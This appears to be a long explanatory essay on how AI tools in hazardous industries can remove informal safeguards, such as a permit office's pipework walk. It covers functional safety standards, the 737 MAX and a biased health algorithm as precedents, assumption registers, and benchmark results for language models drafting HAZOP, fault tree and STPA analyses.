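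A short calculation shows why testing alone rarely provides the number. If a system fails with probability p on each independent test, the chance that it passes n tests without a failure is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If a system fails with probability p on each demand, the chance that it passes n independent tests without a failure falls to 5% when n is about 3/p. A developer therefore needs about 3,000 tests without a failure to claim, with 95% confidence, that the system fails less than once in 1,000 demands, the threshold for SIL 3. For a SIL 3 function in continuous use, the developer needs 30 million hours without a dangerous failure, which is more than 3,400 years for a single unit. The test conditions also have to resemble those in use.

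Machine learning makes it harder to rely on prescribed methods. Developers of conventional software write a specification and show that the program meets it. ISO/IEC explain that functions with AI depend less on a specification and more on the data that shapes their behaviour. Reviewers can examine how developers collected the data and trained the model, but they usually cannot trace a particular wrong answer to a faulty line of code.

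### Confidence in tools

Engineers also use software to build safety systems, and an error in a tool can cause an error in the system. The current edition of IEC 61508, from 2010, divides off-line tools, those used during development, into three classes. A text editor is in class T1 because its output does not become part of the running program. A testing tool is in T2 because it can fail to reveal a defect but cannot introduce one. A compiler, which turns source code into the running program, is in T3 because it can introduce defects. Tools in the higher classes need more justification, which for T3 includes evidence that the tool works as documented.

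The draft third edition goes further. Its software part includes a binding annex on confidence in off-line tools, with measures for planning a tool's use, qualifying it and classifying it in context. The part on definitions distinguishes direct verification of a tool's output, which depends on no other software tool, from indirect verification, which may depend on one. This distinction would be useful in the permit office, where a person who checks the plan against the pipework verifies it directly, but a second program that checks the plan against the drawing does not.

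But none of these tool requirements apply to the assistant, because it drafts plans for fitters and does not write safety software. They come closer to applying when AI writes part of a hazard analysis, but they have limits there too.

### How the third edition sorts AI

When TR 5469 came out in 2024, mature functional safety standards did not deal with AI, and some explicitly forbade it. The report sorted AI by how far existing methods apply to it. The draft third edition adopts this idea under the name "software technology classes".

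| Class | Can developers use existing functional safety methods? | Treatment in the 2025 draft of IEC 61508 |
|---|---|---|
| I | Yes | The standard applies |
| II | In part, with additional methods to fill the gap | The standard applies together with ISO/IEC TS 22440 |
| III | No, and nobody knows additional methods that would be enough | Not in the list of software the standard applies to, although the hardware running it can still have a SIL |

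The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), an identical national edition of TR 5469, gives some idea of how to classify systems. Engineers can often build a simple linear function by hand and check it against what they know, which puts it in class I. Deep learning models are more likely to be in class II or III, even when the ordinary software library beneath them is in class I. If the assistant in the permit office uses a large language model, it would probably be in one of these harder classes.

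TR 5469 combines the class with a usage level, from A to D. At level A the AI works inside the safety system, and at level B engineers use it only to develop that system. At level C the AI is outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly, for example by changing how often a protection system has to act. At level D the AI is separated enough that it cannot affect the safety function at all. According to the report, no adequate methods were known for class III technology at any level except D.

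The permit assistant could fit level C, but only on a generous reading in which it qualifies because its mistakes change how often people depend on the remaining safeguards. The levels refer to electrical, electronic and programmable safety systems, while the office's main safeguard is a locked valve. ISO/IEC also describe risk reduction as three steps in order of priority: safe design, then protective devices, then information for users. TR 5469 offers methods for AI only in the second step, and instructions to fitters about which valves to lock are closer to the third. The question is open, because an earlier IEC overview lists decision-support tools among the systems to which the standard can apply, but a plant could not count on an assessor to accept the generous reading.

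The new edition will not settle this. In its current entry for Part 1, IEC (2026) lists more detailed requirements on competence and new requirements on the independence of the people who check safety work. It describes the change on AI as a clarification of scope, with references to guidance elsewhere. The 2025 draft notes that a person can be part of a safety-related system, but it does not consider human factors in detail.

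Both documents were still unfinished at the latest check. Voting on the text of Part 1 closed on 13 November 2026, and IEC still lists it as in development. IEC registered the final draft of Part 3, which covers software, for approval in June. On its *Standards Development* page, the 61508 Association, an industry group for users of the standard, gives early 2027 as the expected date for the new edition.

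TS 22440 seems further behind. BSI, the British standards body, describes it as the work of a joint group from the international committees on AI and on functional safety. *Artificial intelligence*, an entry by the German standards body DIN, lists Part 1, which contains the requirements, as a project that began in February 2025. ISO/IEC closed comments on a committee draft of Part 3, which contains the examples, in April 2026. IEC may therefore publish a standard that refers developers of class II systems to a specification that is not yet available. Until the new edition is published, the 2010 edition applies, with TR 5469 as advice.

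### What nuclear and aviation regulators found

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had Southwest Research Institute, a non-profit research organisation, examine its regulatory guides, which describe acceptable ways of meeting the regulations. The institute's researchers considered whether each guide would still work if a licensee used AI, and reported in October 2024. They found no difficulty with most of the guides, but identified potential gaps in areas including periodic testing and monitoring, software for critical applications, and training and human factors.

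Another group of potential gaps concerned what the researchers called implied manual actions, where guidance assumes that a person does a task and so never states the requirement. A plant can hand such a task to software and still comply with every written sentence. The permit office did much the same with the walk, and the finding suggests that this kind of omission can occur in a regulator's guidance as well as in one plant's procedures. The assessment examined only documents, so it identifies where trouble could arise but not how often it does.

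In November 2025, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) proposed new requirements for AI trustworthiness (NPA 2025-07). Under established methods, developers of aircraft software trace code back to written requirements, but this does not work for behaviour that a model has learned from data. EASA therefore proposed additional assurance for the data and the learning process, along with provisions on human factors and ethics. The proposal covers machine learning that assists people or works alongside them, and leaves more autonomous systems for later.

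In effect, EASA judged that the existing aviation framework could stay but that its methods for showing that software is safe did not cover learned behaviour. The proposal has no force until the agency adopts it in a formal decision. An airline or manufacturer that wants to rely on it should first check whether, and in what form, EASA has adopted it.

### What these standards take for granted

Four assumptions recur in the chemical, aviation and functional safety rules. They were reasonable for pumps, relief valves and conventional software, but each is harder to justify for AI.

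The standards rely on people being able to recognise a failure. A relief valve that sticks will fail its next test, and a catastrophic release is hard to miss, but a plan with the wrong valves looks like a correct one. People can also mistake good behaviour for a fault. The Bureau of Indian Standards edition of TR 5469 gives the example of a driver who, unaware of black ice on the road, takes over from an autonomous car because it seems too cautious. The American chemical rule offers some help because it requires the hazard analysis to address what happens when an administrative control fails. A team could read this as a duty to ask how anyone would know that a permit was wrong.

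They also assume that safeguards are independent, or that engineers can estimate how dependent they are. Suppose two pressure sensors each fail on 1 demand in 100. If they fail independently, both fail on 1 demand in 10,000. But if 5% of each sensor's failures come from a shared cause, such as the same faulty calibration, both fail on about 6 demands in 10,000. Engineers have long made this correction for hardware, and IEC lists requirements on common cause failures among the changes to Part 2 of the new edition. No similar correction exists for a human reviewer who has read the AI's answer first. The chemical rule does require the hazard analysis to cover controls "and their interrelationships", which is broad enough to include a writer and a reviewer who depend on the same drawing.

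In these standards, a change is a discrete event that somebody knows about. Management of change begins when a person fills in a form, and nobody has a reason to do that when a supplier updates a system without announcing it. Some systems also keep learning in use, and ISO/IEC point out that continuous improvement of a model undermines earlier verification because the behaviour gradually moves away from what people tested. Annex 19's open wording on change could cover both cases, and so could the American rule if a plant treats the AI's behaviour as part of its safe work practices.

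The standards also rely on competence lasting from one training session to the next. A refresher every three years may be enough for an operator who practises the skill by running the process every day. But over three years the permit office would issue 67,500 permits from AI drafts, and a writer might never trace a pipe. The American rule requires more frequent refreshers if necessary, and the employer sets the frequency in consultation with the employees. A plant that applied this to its permit writers could have them trace real pipework every few months and keep the results as its record of competence.

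## Finding the assumptions that automation repeats faster

The permit office assumed, without checking, that its drawings matched the pipework. The writers corrected mismatches on their walk, so the plant's records didn't show that the drawings alone would have led to about three bad plans a fortnight.

Automating work as the procedure describes it is dangerous because it removes unwritten steps such as the walk. The tool then repeats the assumptions those steps used to correct, as quickly as it produces drafts.

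### How the errors multiply

Suppose an office handles N jobs a day, its assumption is false for a fraction q of them, and a human step catches a fraction c of those. The number of errors that get past the step each day is

N × q × (1 − c)

In the permit office, q is 1 in 200, and losing the walk cut c from 0.9 to zero. Together with the higher volume, that raised the number of wrong plans reaching the reviewers each day from 0.03 to 0.45, or 15 times as many, although the assistant added no errors of its own.

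| Wrong plans reaching review each day | 60 permits a day | 90 permits a day |
|---|---|---|
| With the walk | 0.03 | 0.045 |
| Without the walk | 0.30 | 0.45 |

Most of the increase comes from losing the walk, which multiplies errors by ten, while the extra volume multiplies them by only 1.5. Slowing the office back down to 60 permits a day would still leave ten times as many errors as before. The increase is also larger when the walk used to catch more errors. If the writers had caught only half the wrong drawings, errors would have tripled. If they had caught 99 in 100, errors would have risen 150-fold. The increase is therefore largest in offices with the most conscientious staff, which look the safest before the change.

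The office also learned from the walks which drawings were wrong. At 60 permits a day, the writers found a mismatch about every four working days and could ask for a correction. Without the walks, the next people who could notice a mismatch are the reviewers and the fitters. Wrong plans accumulate until someone notices and the office changes how it works.

| Working days until somebody notices | Wrong plans reaching review, before the AI | With the AI |
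|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.15 | 2.25 |
| 20 | 0.6 | 9 |
| 250 | 7.5 | 112.5 |

If the old office would have noticed a problem within a week and the new one takes a year, the right comparison is between 0.15 and 112.5. The second number is 750 times the first because the daily rate is 15 times as high and the delay is 50 times as long. Both numbers count plans that reach review, not injuries, and the plant would have to measure how many of those plans the reviewers stop.

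In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), specialists in the assurance of critical systems, want people deciding whether to deploy a system to ask how much harm could occur before anyone detects a bad decision, and whether recovery would be possible. They also warn that minor risks may become intolerable "when replicated on a vast scale".

### Pilots' reactions in the Boeing 737 MAX

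The best-documented precedent involves conventional automation. NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a report by the US transport accident investigator, examines how Boeing assessed flight software called MCAS. MCAS moved the tail stabiliser to push the aircraft's nose down when a sensor indicated the nose was too high relative to the airflow. If the pilots countered the movement and the sensor reading stayed high, the software pushed the nose down again after five seconds.

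When Boeing assessed what would happen if MCAS activated when it should not, it assumed that pilots would readily recognise the movement, override it with the normal controls without exceptional skill or strength, act immediately to relieve the force on the controls, and follow the procedure they had memorised. Boeing used these assumptions for all its models, and they were consistent with guidance from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). On this basis, Boeing classed the hazard as "major", below "hazardous" and "catastrophic". The class determined how strict the design requirements were.

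Boeing also had pilots try the failure in a simulator, but it simulated only the stabiliser movement, not the sensor fault that might cause it. In a real aircraft, a false reading from that sensor also shakes the control column and sets off warnings that the airspeed and altitude readings disagree. The simulator pilots therefore had only one problem to diagnose, instead of the several that airline pilots would face at once.

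In October 2018 a Lion Air 737 MAX took off with one sensor reading about 20 degrees higher than the other. After the crew retracted the flaps for the last time, the plane automatically pushed its nose down more than 20 times in six minutes. The crew countered each movement, but only partly for the last few, and all 189 people on board died. An Ethiopian Airlines crash in March 2019, also after a false sensor reading, killed 157.

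Unlike the assumptions in the permit office, Boeing's were written down, but Boeing had not checked them under the conditions a real fault would create. The first evidence against them came before anyone died. On the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight, a different crew met the same fault, noticed the automatic trimming only after several inputs, and eventually cut off power to it. The NTSB found that the pilots' responses differed across the three flights and did not match Boeing's assumptions on any of them. The significance of that earlier flight is easy to see in hindsight, but someone assigned to look for crews who did not react as assumed would have had a reason to act.

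The NTSB stressed that its report did not analyse the pilots' actions, which it left to the Indonesian and Ethiopian investigations. Its seven recommendations to the FAA included making manufacturers consider every alert that might accompany a fault, and developing methods to validate assumptions about how pilots respond.

Bloomfield and Rushby see the crashes as an egregious example of a common pattern. They say no modern aircraft accident has resulted from a failure to verify that software met its safety requirements. They trace all the failures to requirements validation, the step where engineers check that the safety requirements deal with all the hazards. The claim is sweeping, but it is consistent with the older British study of control systems, in which mistakes in specification were the most common primary cause.

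### Cost as a measure of need

An assumption about what a number means can spread in the same way. American health systems use commercial algorithms to choose patients for extra help with complex conditions. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm*, studied a widely used one that affected millions of people. They found that Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same risk score, and had more signs of uncontrolled illness.

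The algorithm predicted what a patient's care would cost, and health systems used the prediction as a measure of need. But they spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, because Black patients had less access to care. Obermeyer and colleagues estimated that correcting the resulting bias would raise the share of Black patients among those receiving extra care from 17.7% to 46.5%.

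Nobody has shown that doctors or nurses used to correct this error before the algorithm arrived, so the case illustrates an error being repeated, not the loss of a human step that caught it. Testing can also miss such an error, because an algorithm can predict cost very accurately and still pick the wrong patients, just as the permit assistant can copy a wrong drawing perfectly. The researchers found the problem by measuring illness directly, much as someone would check the drawing by walking the pipework.

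### Generative AI

It is hard to find a case of generative AI in hazardous work that is as well documented as these two. The closest is from city government, a chatbot that New York City deployed to help businesses understand the law. *Human and Organizational Factors in AI Risk Management* (2025), the National Academies' proceedings of a series of American workshops, describes the case. In March 2024, the news outlet The Markup reported that the chatbot gave wrong information, which put workers and tenants at risk of having their rights violated.

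Unlike in the permit office, the chatbot produced the errors itself, but in both cases the people harmed would have to discover them. Aiha Nguyen of Data & Society, a research institute, told the workshop that the law would not automatically protect these people, who would have to know which law a business had broken and file a complaint. A tenant who has never heard of a right is unlikely to complain about losing it, so the wrong advice could continue for a long time. Nguyen gave no figure for how many people the advice affected.

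One firm in the British survey claimed accuracy above 90% for its GPT-4 safety documents, but this figure means little unless we know what the firm compared them with. If it used its own procedures, any mistake the documents repeated from them would have counted as correct.

### Watching how people do the work

To find its unexamined assumptions, an organisation has to start before the tool arrives, while people still do the work the old way. Safety specialists distinguish work as imagined, which procedures and managers describe, from work as done.

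In Human Reliability's *AI Agents and Human Performance*, consultant Dominic Furniss describes studying how automation might fit into hospital intensive care. He and a colleague found that nurses sometimes gave medication without a prescription. This broke the hospital's rules, but nurses did it when a patient needed a drug urgently and no doctor was available. For some drugs, experienced nurses judged this less risky than waiting. An AI prescribing system designed from the rules might have blocked them. The researchers thought of a better design, in which the nurse would record the drug and the system would flag it for a doctor to authorise. The nurses rejected this because they expected managers to respond by stopping the practice.

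This is one anecdote from a consultancy that sells this kind of analysis, but the difficulty is real. Staff may hide the steps that matter most, particularly if those steps break a rule or take time that a manager would like to save. To get honest answers, a plant has to promise that nobody will suffer for giving them, and it may need an outsider to ask the questions.

An observer can also easily miss the value of an informal safeguard, because most of the time it catches nothing. A writer's walk revealed a wrong drawing in 0.45% of jobs. Someone who observed 20 jobs would have had only a 9% chance of seeing this happen, and would probably have reported that writers spend a lot of time walking and find nothing. A 95% chance of seeing at least one catch would have required observing about 660 jobs, the whole office's output for 11 days.

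So the observer also has to ask what each step is for and when it last changed the result. Together, the writers found a wrong drawing every four days, so somebody would have remembered a recent one. Old drafts with corrections on them would help too. For each step that the AI will remove, the plant can then list what the person saw or learned that the AI and its users will miss. On the walk, a writer might also have noticed scaffolding in front of a valve or another crew working on the same line.

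A step in a work process can provide a safeguard that does not look like one. At the National Academies workshop, Cristina Banks of the University of California, Berkeley, described a call centre that automated its easy calls to save labour. Those calls had given staff a rest between difficult ones, and without them staff stress and anxiety rose. In a control room or a hospital pharmacy, losing that rest would be a safety problem because staff would be tired.

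### Keeping a register of assumptions

Once the plant has found an assumption, somebody has to keep checking it. In *A Systems Approach to Risk Management Through Leading Safety Indicators*, Leveson (2015), an engineer at MIT, proposes doing this with leading indicators, which are warning signs that appear before an accident. Companies often choose general ones, such as the maintenance backlog, but Leveson thinks decades of work on those have achieved little. She would derive the indicators from the assumptions on which a particular system's safety depends, including assumptions about managers and staff.

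For each indicator, the organisation records which assumption it concerns, how and when to check it, and what to do if the assumption has failed. The organisation also assigns people to check and follow up, who may need to be independent of managers under pressure to deliver. Leveson wants the response agreed in advance, because people who receive bad news without a plan tend to explain it away.

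A register for the permit office might look like this.

| Assumption | Owner | Check | Sign that it has failed | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The drawings match the pipework | Head of the drawing office | A writer walks 10 of each day's 90 jobs, chosen at random | Four or more mismatches in a month | Walk every job in the affected areas until the drawings are right |
| Contractors report every pipe they move | Projects manager | Compare finished contracts with drawing updates each month | A contract that moved pipes but led to no update | Survey the pipework before issuing permits there |
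| The assistant reads the latest issue of each drawing | System administrator | Compare issue numbers on 20 drafts a week | One out-of-date drawing | Withdraw open permits based on it |
| Fitters report pressure in a line that should be empty | Maintenance supervisor | Talk to two crews each month | A crew describes a case nobody reported | Find out why, and recheck recent permits for that area |

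The office would correct any wrong drawing it found, but the plant would also need to decide how many mismatches in a month should trigger the wider response. Ten walks a day come to about 210 a month, which would normally reveal about one mismatch. A threshold of four would produce a false alarm in only about one month in 60. However, if errors became four times as common, affecting 1 job in 50, the plant would reach that threshold in only about half of months. It would take two months on average to detect the change, and in that time about 67 wrong plans would reach review from the jobs nobody walked. With a threshold of two, the plant would detect the change in the first month nearly nine times in ten, but it would also have a false alarm in about one month in four. The lower threshold is probably better, because the check requires just a few extra walks.

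A register can also fail if a change removes both a safeguard and its warning sign. Leveson describes how this happened at the Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, which released a toxic gas in 1984 in one of the worst industrial accidents in history. When staff turned off the refrigeration that kept a chemical cool, they also raised the temperature at which the alarm would sound, so nobody would get an early warning. A plant does much the same if it learns about wrong drawings only from its permit writers and then ends their walks.

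The evidence that such registers work is limited. Leveson reports that other researchers tried a related method at a drinking-water treatment plant and identified 43 warning signs, six of which the plant already used. Managers and staff considered 14 important enough to add to their safety management system. The trial shows that a structured search can find signs that experienced people value but had not been using. It does not show that such a search prevents accidents. Leveson developed the underlying accident model, and the oil company BP partly funded her work.

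Other methods start from the same idea. *Developing Leading Safety Indicators using the Functional Resonance Analysis Method* derives indicators from a model of how tasks affect one another. Its example is the transfer of hazardous materials from road tankers to storage.

### What to test first

A thorough search will produce more assumptions than anyone can check every week. Safety engineers commonly rank risks by multiplying severity by likelihood, but Leveson distrusts estimates of likelihood, especially for new technology and human behaviour. She cites the Boeing 787's lithium-ion batteries, which were estimated to fail once in 10 million flight hours but failed twice in the first 52,000, nearly 400 times the predicted rate.

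Leveson would ask only whether an assumption could plausibly fail during the system's life. If it could, it stays on the list, and the severity of the possible harm determines its priority. This test is cruder than estimating a probability, and someone might object that almost any assumption could plausibly fail. Leveson answers that keeping an assumption on the list does not require an expensive control, because an occasional check may be enough.

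Suppose 18 of the permit office's 90 daily jobs involve acid or high pressure, and the office restores the walk only for those jobs. Wrong plans for the dangerous jobs fall from 0.09 to 0.009 a day. The total reaching review falls only from 0.45 to 0.369, because the other 72 jobs still get no walk. A manager who tracked only the total might conclude that the walks were not worth the time.

### Examining doubts about the safety argument

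A register helps with assumptions that people have already found. A safety case can reveal others if the people writing it look for weaknesses in their own argument. *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) explains how to do this with a method they proposed in *Assurance 2.0* (2020).

The method separates what somebody measured from the useful conclusion people draw from it. The permit office's reviewers may establish that a plan agrees with the drawing, but the useful conclusion is that the plan isolates the pipe. That conclusion follows only if the drawing matches the plant. Anyone using the method must state such a condition and either support it or openly label it an assumption.

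Bloomfield and Rushby also ask how well evidence distinguishes a true claim from a false one. Comparing the plan with the drawing doesn't test whether the drawing is right, so the chance that the drawing is wrong remains 1 in 200 after this check. The walk was much better evidence because it missed only a tenth of the wrong drawings. When it found no problem, the chance fell to about 1 in 2,000.

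Anyone who doubts part of the argument attaches the doubt to that part. Bloomfield and Rushby call a doubt a defeater once it is specific enough to investigate, such as "some drawings do not match the plant". If investigation refutes the defeater, the people making the argument keep it on record for later readers. If investigation confirms it, they have to change the argument, and perhaps the system, unless they judge the flaw insignificant and openly accept it as a residual doubt. Until somebody investigates, the claim counts as unsupported. This puts the burden on the people who want to use the system, so a plant could not claim that its permits were safe while a doubt about its drawings was unanswered.

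A good answer can also go out of date. *Defeater Cards* (2026) proposes recording each doubt with the assumptions people made when they judged it, so that a change in circumstances prompts them to look again. Years ago, the permit office might have dismissed the doubt about its drawings with the note "writers walk the pipework". When the walks ended, that note would have given the office a reason to reopen the question.

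These methods have little track record for this purpose. Bloomfield and Rushby say that the explicit use of defeaters is new and needs further evaluation, and their 2024 paper is mainly about traditional computer systems. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) applies the method to the misuse of AI for cyberattacks and adds a way to decide which doubts to tackle first. It cites a study of 19 practitioners, no more than two of whom named Assurance 2.0 as a way of gaining confidence. A small plant could still adopt the central habit of Assurance 2.0 by writing down the strongest doubt about each safeguard and having somebody other than the safeguard's owner investigate it.

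### Whether a good hazard analysis already does this

Experienced safety engineers may object that none of this is new, because a good hazard analysis already looks for safeguards that a change would remove. They are partly right. Leveson herself says that developers already consider most of these assumptions but may not document them. The American chemical rule's requirements on human factors and team experience also support the objection. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that diligently using an established method might be enough to support a claim that a team has found all the hazards.

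At the permit office, a hazard analysis would probably have found the lost walk if:

- the plant had treated the assistant as a change and done the analysis before anyone used it;
- the team had analysed the preparation of permits as a task, as well as the pipes and vessels;
- a permit writer had taken part and felt free to describe what writers really did;
- the team had checked its own documents against the plant.

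A team doing a hazard and operability study usually works from the same piping diagrams as the AI assistant. If a diagram omits a pipe, the team will not ask what could flow through it. Letting an AI tool draft the analysis from those diagrams would not reveal the missing pipe.

The 737 MAX is the harder case for the objectors, because Boeing did carry out a hazard analysis, followed official guidance and tested the hazard with pilots. The analysis addressed the right question, which was how crews would react, but Boeing relied on a standard assumption and tested it without the other alarms. The NTSB notes that a joint study by the FAA and industry had already concluded in 2002 that existing methods for assessing human error were not "very satisfactory". Diligence does not help much if the method is weak at assessing human behaviour, which is much of what an AI tool changes.

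Plant managers who believe their hazard analysis is good enough can test this in an afternoon by giving the section on permits to two experienced permit writers and asking what they do that the section leaves out.

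## Using AI to write hazard analyses

Plants rely on hazard analysis to show when a change has removed a safeguard, and some teams now have AI write part of that analysis. A hazard missing from the analysis will probably also be missing from the procedures, training and alarms based on it. In the permit office, the assistant ended the walk, and a hazard analysis written by another AI tool could miss the loss of that safeguard.

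The risk of using AI to write hazard analyses depends on how well models write them and on how people search for hazards after reading a model's answer.

### The three methods

A HAZOP team records the causes, consequences and safeguards for each deviation, such as reversed flow, in a worksheet. A fault tree shows how failures combine to cause an accident, using AND gates (all must happen) and OR gates (any one is enough).

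Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Leveson developed, treats a system as controllers that give instructions and receive feedback. The analyst asks whether it could be dangerous for a controller to give an instruction, omit it, give it at the wrong time, or maintain it for too long or too short a time. Each dangerous case is called an unsafe control action. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) points out that STPA can identify losses that occur even when every component works properly. The lost walk fits this description, because a permit is an instruction to the fitters and the walk gave the permit writer feedback from the pipework.

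### Tests of language models

In *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?* (2026), Lee, Park and colleagues gave GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Llama and Gemini the same piping diagram and compared the resulting worksheets with one that experts had prepared. Although all four models scored above 86% for similarity to the experts' worksheet, only 19% to 37% of their scenarios were valid.

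Gemini produced the most scenarios, about 34 per worksheet. At most about 13 of them would be valid, so an expert would have to read and reject about 21 or more. The models also relied heavily on procedures as safeguards, and procedures are easy to lose without anyone noticing, as the permit office found.

GPT-4o dates from 2024, and no one seems to have published a scored repeat of this test with newer models. *Benchmarking Large Language Model Workflows for Efficient HAZOP Study Generation* (Liang and Sin, 2026) follows up the test with a system that writes about 200 worksheet rows in 20 minutes. Its evaluation relies on experts' opinions because few industrial worksheets are available for comparison. *AI's Journey to Becoming the Best Process Safety Engineer in the Room*, in The Chemical Engineer, describes a trial in which a week of refining the instructions improved the results dramatically,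 but the output always contained some inventions, such as failure modes that were not credible.

In a small example from *Impact of Generative AI (Large Language Models) on the PRA model construction* (2024), a user asked Microsoft Copilot for the fault tree of a system that works as long as two of its three components do. Such a system fails if any two components fail, so the tree should list three pairs, but Copilot listed only two. If each component fails independently 1 time in 100, the incomplete tree gives a failure probability of about 2 in 10,000 instead of 3 in 10,000. A current model may well get this right, but an engineer could easily overlook the same omission in a tree with 140 entries.

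The fault trees in *JFTA-Bench* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) are that size on average, but the benchmark tests how well models use finished trees, not how well they build them. Models had to use a tree to diagnose a breakdown while a simulated user gave vague answers and sometimes corrected earlier ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, finding all the faults in 53.76% of cases. Experts wrote 3 of the 126 trees, and GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 drafted the rest for experts to review.

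The STPA results are mostly older. *Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models* (Qi, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) tested ChatGPT on an automatic emergency brake and a system for managing electricity demand, and concluded that it may be inadequate without human intervention. The abstract of the 2025 journal version adds that with careful design it could outperform human experts. In *Large language models powered system safety assessment* (Kaya, Bovell and Sujan, 2025), ChatGPT and Gemini both showed weaknesses when working alone. Siddique also cites a 2024 test in which about half of the unsafe control actions from ChatGPT-4 needed expert correction.

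*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) tests newer models, but the researchers built the tool they were testing. For every instruction in the system, the tool creates four blanks, one for each way the instruction could be unsafe. The model must fill each blank or explain why it does not apply. With models from five suppliers, the tool listed between 45 and 183 unsafe control actions per system.

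This prevents the model from skipping a case, but only for the controllers and instructions on its list, and the model writes that list itself. If nobody tells the model about the walk, the tool can fill in every blank and still produce an analysis of a permit office that has no walk.

### Rating the risk

The largest recent test comes from the car industry. *SAFARI* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) collected 3,000 cases from real projects and tested nine models, including GPT-5.5, on 1,000 of them. All the cases concern one malfunction, in which a car produces drive force when it should not. The method follows ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles. The analyst describes the hazardous event, then rates how severe the harm would be, how often the situation arises and how easily people could avoid the harm. A fixed table converts the three ratings into a risk class, which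 determines how strict the safety requirements are.

The models identified the people at risk almost perfectly but classified the risk badly. GPT-5.5 had the best classification score, 0.261 on a scale where 1 is perfect and rare classes count as much as common ones. A simple set of rules about speeds, roads and weather scored 0.171, which was better than 5 of the 18 combinations of model and prompt.

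Asking the models to reason step by step made some of the most dangerous errors more common. The share of cases they wrongly put in the lowest class, which requires no special safety measures, rose from 14.9% to 41.0%. Yet one model's plain accuracy reached 53.3% with this method, the highest in the test. The lowest class is common in the data, so a model can raise its accuracy by choosing that class too often.

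Wu and colleagues conclude that the models write plausible descriptions of hazards but rate them unreliably. The descriptions also deserve some doubt, because the best score for getting the chain of events right in its setting was 0.2 out of 1. In one example, the experts described a car on a downhill road and the model wrote "straight urban road". The scenario as printed does not mention a slope, so the mismatch may be partly due to the test.

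A plant could reasonably use a current model to list possible hazards, but on this evidence people should decide which ones matter.

### The competence shadow

These tests all judge the model's answer, but Siddique is more concerned with its effect on the people who read it. He uses the term "competence shadow" for the way an AI's analysis narrows human reasoning, so that people do not think of hazards the AI left out. He divides competence in safety engineering into domain knowledge, knowledge of standards, operational experience, understanding of context, and judgment. He considers AI strongest on standards and weak on the last three. If he is right, AI would tend to omit hazards that take knowledge of a particular plant to identify.

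Siddique describes four mechanisms and gives each a value between 0 and 1, where 1 means no effect. In his example, a person working alone finds 85% of the hazards and the AI alone finds 65%. The last column gives the share that the two find together when the AI goes first. Each figure includes the effects of that row's mechanism and all those above it.

| Mechanism | What happens | Value | Hazards found |
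|---|---|---|---|
| None | The reviewer searches as well as someone who has not seen the AI's answer | – | 94.8% |
| Scope framing | The AI's categories make hazards outside them harder to think of | 0.8 | 88.8% |
| Attention allocation | Reviewers spend 70% of their effort checking what the AI wrote and 30% looking for what it missed | 0.3 | 72.1% |
| Confidence asymmetry | Reviewers doubt a hazard that the AI did not mention, and drop some of these | 0.7 | 70.0% |
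| Time compression | Managers see a draft within minutes and cut the time for the analysis | 0.6 | 68.0% |

The formula for AI-first review is

Q = A + (1 − A) × [1 − (1 − s × t × H)ᵏ]

Here Q is the share of hazards found, A is the share the AI finds, H is the share a person finds alone, t is the value for time compression and k is the number of reviewers. The other three mechanisms multiply to give s, which is 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.168. With one reviewer,

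Q = 0.65 + 0.35 × 0.168 × 0.6 × 0.85 = 0.68

The AI finds 65% of the hazards, and the reviewer finds fewer than one in ten of the rest, bringing the total to 68%. The same reviewer would have found 85% without the AI.

Nobody measured these values, which Siddique calls illustrative. He asks for controlled studies, but none seems to have tested the model yet. The nearest evidence he cites is a field experiment with 758 consultants, whose performance fell by 19 percentage points when they used AI for tasks beyond its abilities. The experiment supports the general concern, but it did not study hazard analysis and provides little evidence about the four values.

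The model also counts a trivial hazard the same as a fatal one and leaves out the invalid items that reviewers must reject. It assumes that reviewers keep every correct item from the AI, and that someone with a tenth of the time finds a tenth as many hazards, although people usually find the obvious ones first.

If each hour of searching instead revealed the same fraction of the remaining hazards, a reviewer with 18% of the usual time for independent search (0.3 × 0.6) would find 29% of the hazards, compared with 15% in Siddique's version. With the effects of framing and doubt included, the pair would find 71% in total, still well below 85%. His conclusion depends much more on the values he uses than on his simplified relationship between search time and hazards found.

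### Errors in the arithmetic

Some of the paper's figures do not follow from its own equations. One is the break-even point, the score the AI needs for AI-first review to match a person working alone:

A ≥ H × (1 − s × t) / (1 − s × t × H)

With the example's values this gives about 0.84, but Siddique prints 0.74. An AI that found 74% of the hazards would bring the total to only 76%. The higher figure strengthens his argument, because it means the AI has to be almost as good as the person it is helping.

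A second problem is that Siddique compares separate analyses, in which three people and the AI work without seeing each other's results and somebody then merges them, with a human baseline of one person. The reported figure is 88%, which is 3 percentage points above that baseline, but almost all of the gain comes from the extra people. The same equation gives 87.8% for the three analysts without the AI and 87.9% with it, a difference of about 0.15 percentage points.

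The AI would help a lone analyst much more than a full team. The equation accounts for blind spots that everyone shares, which reduce one analyst's result to 77.5%. Adding a separate AI analysis raises it to 84.3%. If the model is roughly right, a small plant with one safety engineer has more to gain from AI than a company that can assemble a full team.

The comparison also treats time inconsistently. Siddique applies a 40% cut in time to AI-first review, but his calculations for the alternatives assume no cut. Yet he writes that separate analyses would keep about 85% of the usual time, and that time pressure also affects human-first work, in which a person completes an analysis before the AI suggests additions. The table applies the same cuts to all four arrangements.

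| Arrangement | Full time | 85% of the time | 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI first, one reviewer | 70% | 69% | 68% |
| Human first, then AI | 90% | 81% | 67% |
| Three people and the AI separately, then merged | 88% | 87% | 85% |
| AI for formatting only | 84% | 71% | 50% |

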